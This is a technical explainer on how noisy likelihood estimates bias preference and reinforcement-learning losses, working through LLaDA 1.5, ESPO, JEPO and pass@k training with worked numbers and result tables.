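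The true loss is 0.313. The loss is 0.693 at z = 0 and 0.127 at z = 2, so the estimated loss averages 0.410. The errors don't cancel because the loss curve is steeper at lower z. The low estimate raises the loss by 0.380, while the high estimate lowers it by only 0.186.

Averaging two draws before computing the loss gives 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The expected loss is then 0.362, and the bias falls from 0.097 to 0.048. In general, the bias with n draws is roughly

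½ · (curvature of the loss at z) · (variance of one draw) / n,

which is 0.098/n here.

More pairs don't help, because with one draw for each, the average loss will be close to 0.410 over a thousand such pairs and closer still over a million.

Training uses the gradient of the loss, which is −σ(−z) · ∇z. At z = 1 the true weight σ(−z) is 0.269, but the weight estimated from one noisy draw averages 0.310, which is 15% too high. At z = −1, where the model still ranks the pair wrongly, the same noise makes the weight 6% too low on average. Noise therefore shrinks the difference in weight between pairs the model has learned and pairs it hasn't. If the same draw also supplies ∇z, any correlation between the weight and ∇z adds bias.

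Bias changes how best to spend a fixed budget. Suppose a batch has m pairs with n draws each, and only the total number of draws, C = m · n, costs anything. If V is the variance of the loss between pairs, the squared error of the average loss is roughly

V · n/C + (0.098/n)².

With V = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the squared error is smallest with six draws for each of about 167 pairs, where it is about eleven times smaller than with one draw for each of 1,000 pairs. The best n grows with the cube root of the budget. For a plain average, which has no bias term, one draw per pair would be best at any budget.

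### Estimating a diffusion model's likelihood

A masked diffusion model has this problem whenever training needs the probability of a response. To estimate log π(y | x), the software picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 at random, hides each token of the response with probability t, and asks the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The average over noise levels and masks is

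B(y | x) = E( (1/t) · Σ log p(y_i | visible tokens, x) ),

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. Dividing by t scales the result up to the whole response.

Estimates from single draws vary a lot. In a 100-token response at t = 0.25, about 25 tokens are hidden and the model has plenty of context, so the hidden tokens' log-probabilities might average −0.2, which gives an estimate of −20. At t = 0.75 the model has much less context, and if the average falls to −0.6, the estimate is −60.

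The number of hidden tokens adds noise too. At t = 0.1, it is typically 10 ± 3, which alone changes the estimate by about 30%. The methods below avoid this by choosing a number of tokens and hiding exactly that many.

B is a lower bound on log π(y | x), also because of curvature. If the model reveals one token at a time in random order, the probability of a response is the average of its probabilities under all possible orders. B averages the logarithms of those probabilities, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Extra draws make the estimate of B more accurate, but they don't change the gap between B and log π(y | x). Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the gap is negligible for a well-trained model.

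### LLaDA 1.5: preference training with fewer errors

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 350,000 preference pairs to produce LLaDA 1.5. They used the DPO loss, but replaced each log-probability with its bound:

z = β · ( B(y₊) − B_ref(y₊) ) − β · ( B(y₋) − B_ref(y₋) ).

Here y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ the rejected one, and B_ref the bound under the reference model. Estimating the four bounds by random masking gives an unbiased estimate of z but a biased estimate of −log σ(z).

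They prove that the variance of the loss over m pairs is (V_data + V_draws)/m, where V_data comes from differences between pairs and V_draws from the masking. The bias doesn't depend on m. They also prove that the bias is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated z, and that V_draws is at most four times its average variance. Both bounds hold because the slope of the loss never exceeds 1, so an error in z can't cause a larger error in the loss.

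These bounds are loose. In the example with z = 1, the bias is 0.097 but the bound is 1. The curvature of the loss never exceeds 1/4, which gives a tighter bound of one-eighth of the variance, or 0.125 in this example. This bound also shows that the bias falls in proportion to 1/n, whereas the standard deviation falls only as 1/√n.

Since both errors depend on the variance of z, Zhu and colleagues reduce it in three ways. The simplest is to use more draws.

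They also give each draw its own noise level. With n_t noise levels and n_mask masks at each, the variance of an estimated bound is

V_t/n_t + V_mask/(n_t · n_mask),

where V_t is the variance between noise levels and V_mask the variance between masks at the same level. For a fixed number of draws, the second term is constant and the first is smallest with one mask per noise level. The algebra is the same as for prompts and responses with a given baseline.

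Finally, they use the same noise levels and masks for the trained model and the reference model. A mask that hides an easy part of the response raises both estimates, and most of the increase cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 20, the difference has a variance of 800 with independent masks and 8 with shared masks that give the estimates a correlation of 0.99. Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling, although statisticians usually call it common random numbers.

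### What the extra draws bought

Zhu and colleagues varied each choice separately. Before preference training, LLaDA scored 78.6 on GSM8K (mathematics), 49.4 on HumanEval (code), 62.2 on IFEval (instructions a program can check) and 10.0 on Arena-Hard (difficult user requests, scored by a language-model judge).

| Noise levels × masks | Shared draws | Variance of z | Gradient variance from masking | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
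|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

The loss from using a single draw depends on the benchmark. One draw gave about a third of the eight-draw gain on GSM8K (1.5 of 4.7 points), but most of it on Arena-Hard (3.5 of 4.3 points), the closest of these benchmarks to human preference. Four draws did nearly as well as eight. The HumanEval differences mean little, because with 164 problems each score has a standard error of about four points.

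The variance formula fits most of the table. The 4 × 1 and 1 × 4 rows imply that about three-quarters of the variance of a single draw comes from the noise level, which agrees with the finding from group diffusion policy optimisation that the noise level matters more than the mask. With that share, the formula predicts a variance of 1.1 with eight draws, close to the measured 1.0, but 8.8 with one draw, a fifth of the measured 44.0. Perhaps a few extreme draws dominated that measurement, or the model trained with one draw gave noisier estimates.

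Sharing draws cut the variance of z about a thousandfold but the gradient variance only about fourfold. Because the reference model is frozen, ∇z contains only the trained model's bounds, with no reference terms to cancel their noise. Sharing therefore reduces noise only in the weight σ(−z), which always lies between 0 and 1. This may be why independent draws lowered benchmark scores so little, and even came with the highest score on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent draws may expose the model to more varied data.

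The experiment doesn't show whether bias or variance caused the losses with one draw. Eight draws take about eight times as much compute as one, and no run used that compute to train on eight times as many pairs with one draw each. The extra pairs would reduce the variance without changing the bias, so such a run could separate the two effects. Zhu and colleagues consider the extra compute acceptable because all the preference training took less than 0.5% of the pretraining compute.

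### ESPO: an exponential of a noisy estimate

When several updates share a batch of responses, the algorithm multiplies each advantage by an importance ratio, the response's current probability divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, estimate this ratio for diffusion models with a method called ESPO (ELBO-based sequence-level policy optimisation; the ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is B). The direct estimate is

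ratio = exp( B(y | x) − B_old(y | x) ).

An exponential exaggerates noise even more than the DPO loss does. If the estimated difference has normally distributed noise with variance v, the ratio is too large by a factor of e^(v/2) on average. This factor is about 1.6 when v is 1 and 90 when v is 9. Ou and colleagues found this version unusable.

ESPO divides the difference by the response length L before taking the exponential. For a 256-token response, this reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 0.012, and the resulting bias falls below 0.01%.

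This fixes the noise, but the result is no longer the true importance ratio. If a response has become twice as likely since the older model wrote it, the true ratio is 2 and ESPO's is 1.003. ESPO therefore does little to correct for the responses coming from an older model, and its ratio serves mainly to detect when the average change per token is large enough to clip. That seems a sensible trade, since a nearly constant ratio can't ruin an update the way a very inaccurate one can.

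ESPO also uses the same masks for the current and older models. On the first update after sampling, the two models are identical, so the estimated difference is exactly zero and the ratio is 1. The update is then linear in the estimated gradient of B, so the masking adds no bias. The exponential can introduce bias only on later updates.

To reduce noise further, ESPO pairs every mask with its complement, which hides exactly the tokens the first mask left visible, so every token of the response contributes to the estimate. The main experiments used two draws, each a pair of masks.

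Some approximations avoid the noise that comes from randomly masking the response. The best known hides the whole response and predicts every token from the prompt alone, but this ignores how the tokens depend on one another. In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, models trained with this approximation hardly learned. Training with the bound split into a separate ratio for each token worked at first and then collapsed. Only the bound for the whole response led to stable training, so in this test a poor approximation did more harm than a noisy estimate.

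### The KL penalty in ESPO

Ou and colleagues compared k1, k2 and k3 as loss terms on Sudoku. Training collapsed with k1, stalled at a low reward with k3, and was stable with k2, which reached the highest reward. The k1 result matches theory, since the gradient of k1 in the loss averages zero.

k3 contains the exponential of the difference between two bounds for the whole response, this time without dividing by the length. If the reference model's bound is higher by 10, that term is about 22,000. Ou and colleagues saw occasional huge spikes in both the penalty and its gradient. k3 was stable in the left-to-right models of the previous section, where the software computes it token by token and from exact probabilities.

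k2 loses its usual weakness here, because ESPO applies it to the response as a whole and so doesn't leave out a token's effect on later ones. With exact log-probabilities and fresh responses, it would give the correct gradient of the whole-response KL divergence.

But the estimates are not exact, and squaring is also nonlinear. If d is the true difference between the two bounds and its estimate has variance v, the expected value of k2 is d²/2 + v/2. The penalty therefore trains the model to have less noisy likelihood estimates as well as to stay close to the reference. This side effect could be harmless, or even useful, but it makes k2's gradient biased when the likelihoods are estimates.

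The choice of k2 alone doesn't explain ESPO's results. When Ou and colleagues used k2 in d1, an earlier method that predicts each token from the prompt alone, Sudoku accuracy stayed between 18.8% and 26.3%, about where it had been with k3.

### Results and the cost of extra draws

These are accuracies for LLaDA, averaged over three limits on response length. The comparison includes d1 and wd1, another method that uses the prompt-only approximation:

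| Task | Before training, % | d1, % | wd1, % | ESPO, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 18.7 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 23.1 | 86.0 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and modest on mathematics. On Sudoku, ESPO raised the score of Dream, the other diffusion model in the study, from 8.5% to 71.8% when the model had to write out its reasoning. But before any reinforcement learning, Dream already solved 98.1% of the puzzles when given a different prompt and room for only a direct answer. ESPO may mostly have taught it to use that skill in a longer format.

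Ou and colleagues also trained with one, two and four draws. On Sudoku, the model learned slowly with one draw and noticeably faster with two or four. On Countdown, where rewards are sparser, the number of draws made much less difference.

Extra draws add proportionally less compute here than in LLaDA 1.5, because most of the compute goes into generating responses. A diffusion model processes the whole response at every generation step, which takes 256 forward passes in the coding set-up. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, training on one draw, which is a pair of masks, uses the equivalent of six forward passes, or 48 over eight updates. Going from one draw to four raises the total from 304 to 448 forward-pass equivalents, an increase of 47%. The measured time for 100 training steps rose by 61%, from 5.6 to 9.1 hours.

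An extra draw thus costs about a sixth as much as an extra response. Suppose V_resp is the part of each response's gradient variance that would remain with an exact likelihood, and V_draw is the part that a single draw adds. At a fixed compute budget, the variance of the update is proportional to

(256 + 48M) · (V_resp + V_draw/M),

where M is the number of draws. It is smallest at

M = √( (256/48) · (V_draw/V_resp) ).

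If the two variances are equal, the best M is about 2.3, close to the two draws that ESPO uses. With one update per batch instead of eight, each draw would take only 6 units of compute and the best M would be about 6.5. This calculation leaves out bias, which is a reason to use somewhat more draws.

### The likelihood of an answer over many chains of thought

Left-to-right models can run into the same problem when the objective involves several responses. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, train a model on problems that have a reference answer but no program to check the model's own answer, such as mathematical proofs. The model writes a chain of thought c, and the software computes the probability π(a* | x, c) that the reference answer a* comes next. The goal is to raise the total probability of a*,

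log π(a* | x) = log E( π(a* | x, c) ),

where the average is over chains of thought. With one chain, the software can compute only log π(a* | x, c), whose average is lower than the goal. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality, and Tang and colleagues call their method JEPO (Jensen's evidence lower bound policy optimisation). With n chains, the model can instead maximise the average of

log( (1/n) · Σ π(a* | x, c_i) ),

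which gets closer to the goal as n grows.

Suppose half of a model's chains give the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The total probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.693. The objective is −1.204 with one chain, −0.949 with two and −0.801 with four.

The gap can change which model scores higher. A model whose every chain gives the answer a probability of 0.35 scores −1.050 at any n. With one chain, it scores higher than the first model, although it is right 35% of the time and the first model is right 50% of the time. With two chains, the first model scores higher.

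If one of two chains gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the one-chain objective with a leave-one-out baseline gives them update weights of +1.10 and −1.10. The two-chain objective gives them +1.61 and −0.59, so it rewards the good chain more and penalises the bad one less.

Tang and colleagues tested both objectives on MATH with Llama 3.1 models, using four chains per problem. The objectives differed only in how they combined the four probabilities, so extra sampling doesn't confound the comparison. The four-chain objective earned clearly more reward at the same KL divergence from the starting model. On test problems it did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer checker, although it never used the checker. Results also improved steadily as the number of chains rose from one to two, four and eight, but the runs with more chains also generated more text.

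The multi-chain objective adds noise because every chain's weight depends on all the others. Tang and colleagues rescale and clip the weights to control them, so the updates follow neither objective exactly.

The logarithm causes the bias. Without it, the objective is the probability of the reference answer, and one chain gives an unbiased estimate. Tang and colleagues prove that using π(a* | x, c) also gives lower variance than sampling an answer and checking whether it matches. But the probability of reproducing a long proof word for word is almost zero for any chain, so the logarithm is hard to avoid for proofs.

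Long before they trained chains of thought, researchers knew that one-sample bounds can be loose. *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) explains that such a bound underestimates the benefit of a model's hidden variables, which contributes to models ignoring them.

### pass@k: a goal that one response can't measure

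For some tasks, a user can try several responses and keep the best. The matching objective, pass@k, is the expected value of the highest reward among k responses. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A single response can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@k when k is 2 or more. The estimator assigns one value to a correct response and another to an incorrect one, so its expected value is linear in p, the probability that a response is correct, while pass@k is nonlinear in p. An unbiased estimator needs at least k responses, because pass@k contains a p^k term and the expected value of an estimator that uses fewer responses contains only lower powers of p.

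Training on pass@k concentrates on prompts the model usually fails, because the gradient of pass@k is k · (1 − p)^(k−1) times the gradient of p, the model's success rate on the prompt. At k = 4, this factor is 2.9 for a prompt the model solves 10% of the time, 0.5 for one it solves 50% of the time, and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time.

Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, derive an unbiased gradient estimate from k responses. Each response's advantage is the highest reward in the group minus the highest reward among the other responses. With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage is 1 for a response that is the only right answer in its group and 0 for every other response. At k = 4, only a quarter of groups contain a non-zero advantage when the prompt's success rate is 50%, and fewer than one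 in 250 do when it is 90%.

The estimate is noisy because so few responses contribute. Tang and colleagues also try subtracting the group's mean advantage, which reduces the noise but adds bias. They derive the objective that the biased version maximises, which is pass@(k − 1) when rewards are right-or-wrong. At k = 4, a group with one right answer gets advantages of 0.75 for that answer and −0.25 for each of the others, the same as under GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Unlike under GRPO, groups with two or more right answers get no update.

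In experiments on MATH with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and k = 4, both versions had a slight advantage over ordinary training. The paper also reports a significant improvement in pass@k on code generation. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, ordinary training raised the average reward fastest, but both pass@k versions raised the highest reward among four samples faster than ordinary training did.

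For an average reward, a developer can choose the number of responses per prompt by weighing noise against compute. Lowering k in pass@k to save compute also changes what the model learns to do, and at k = 1 the objective is the ordinary success rate.
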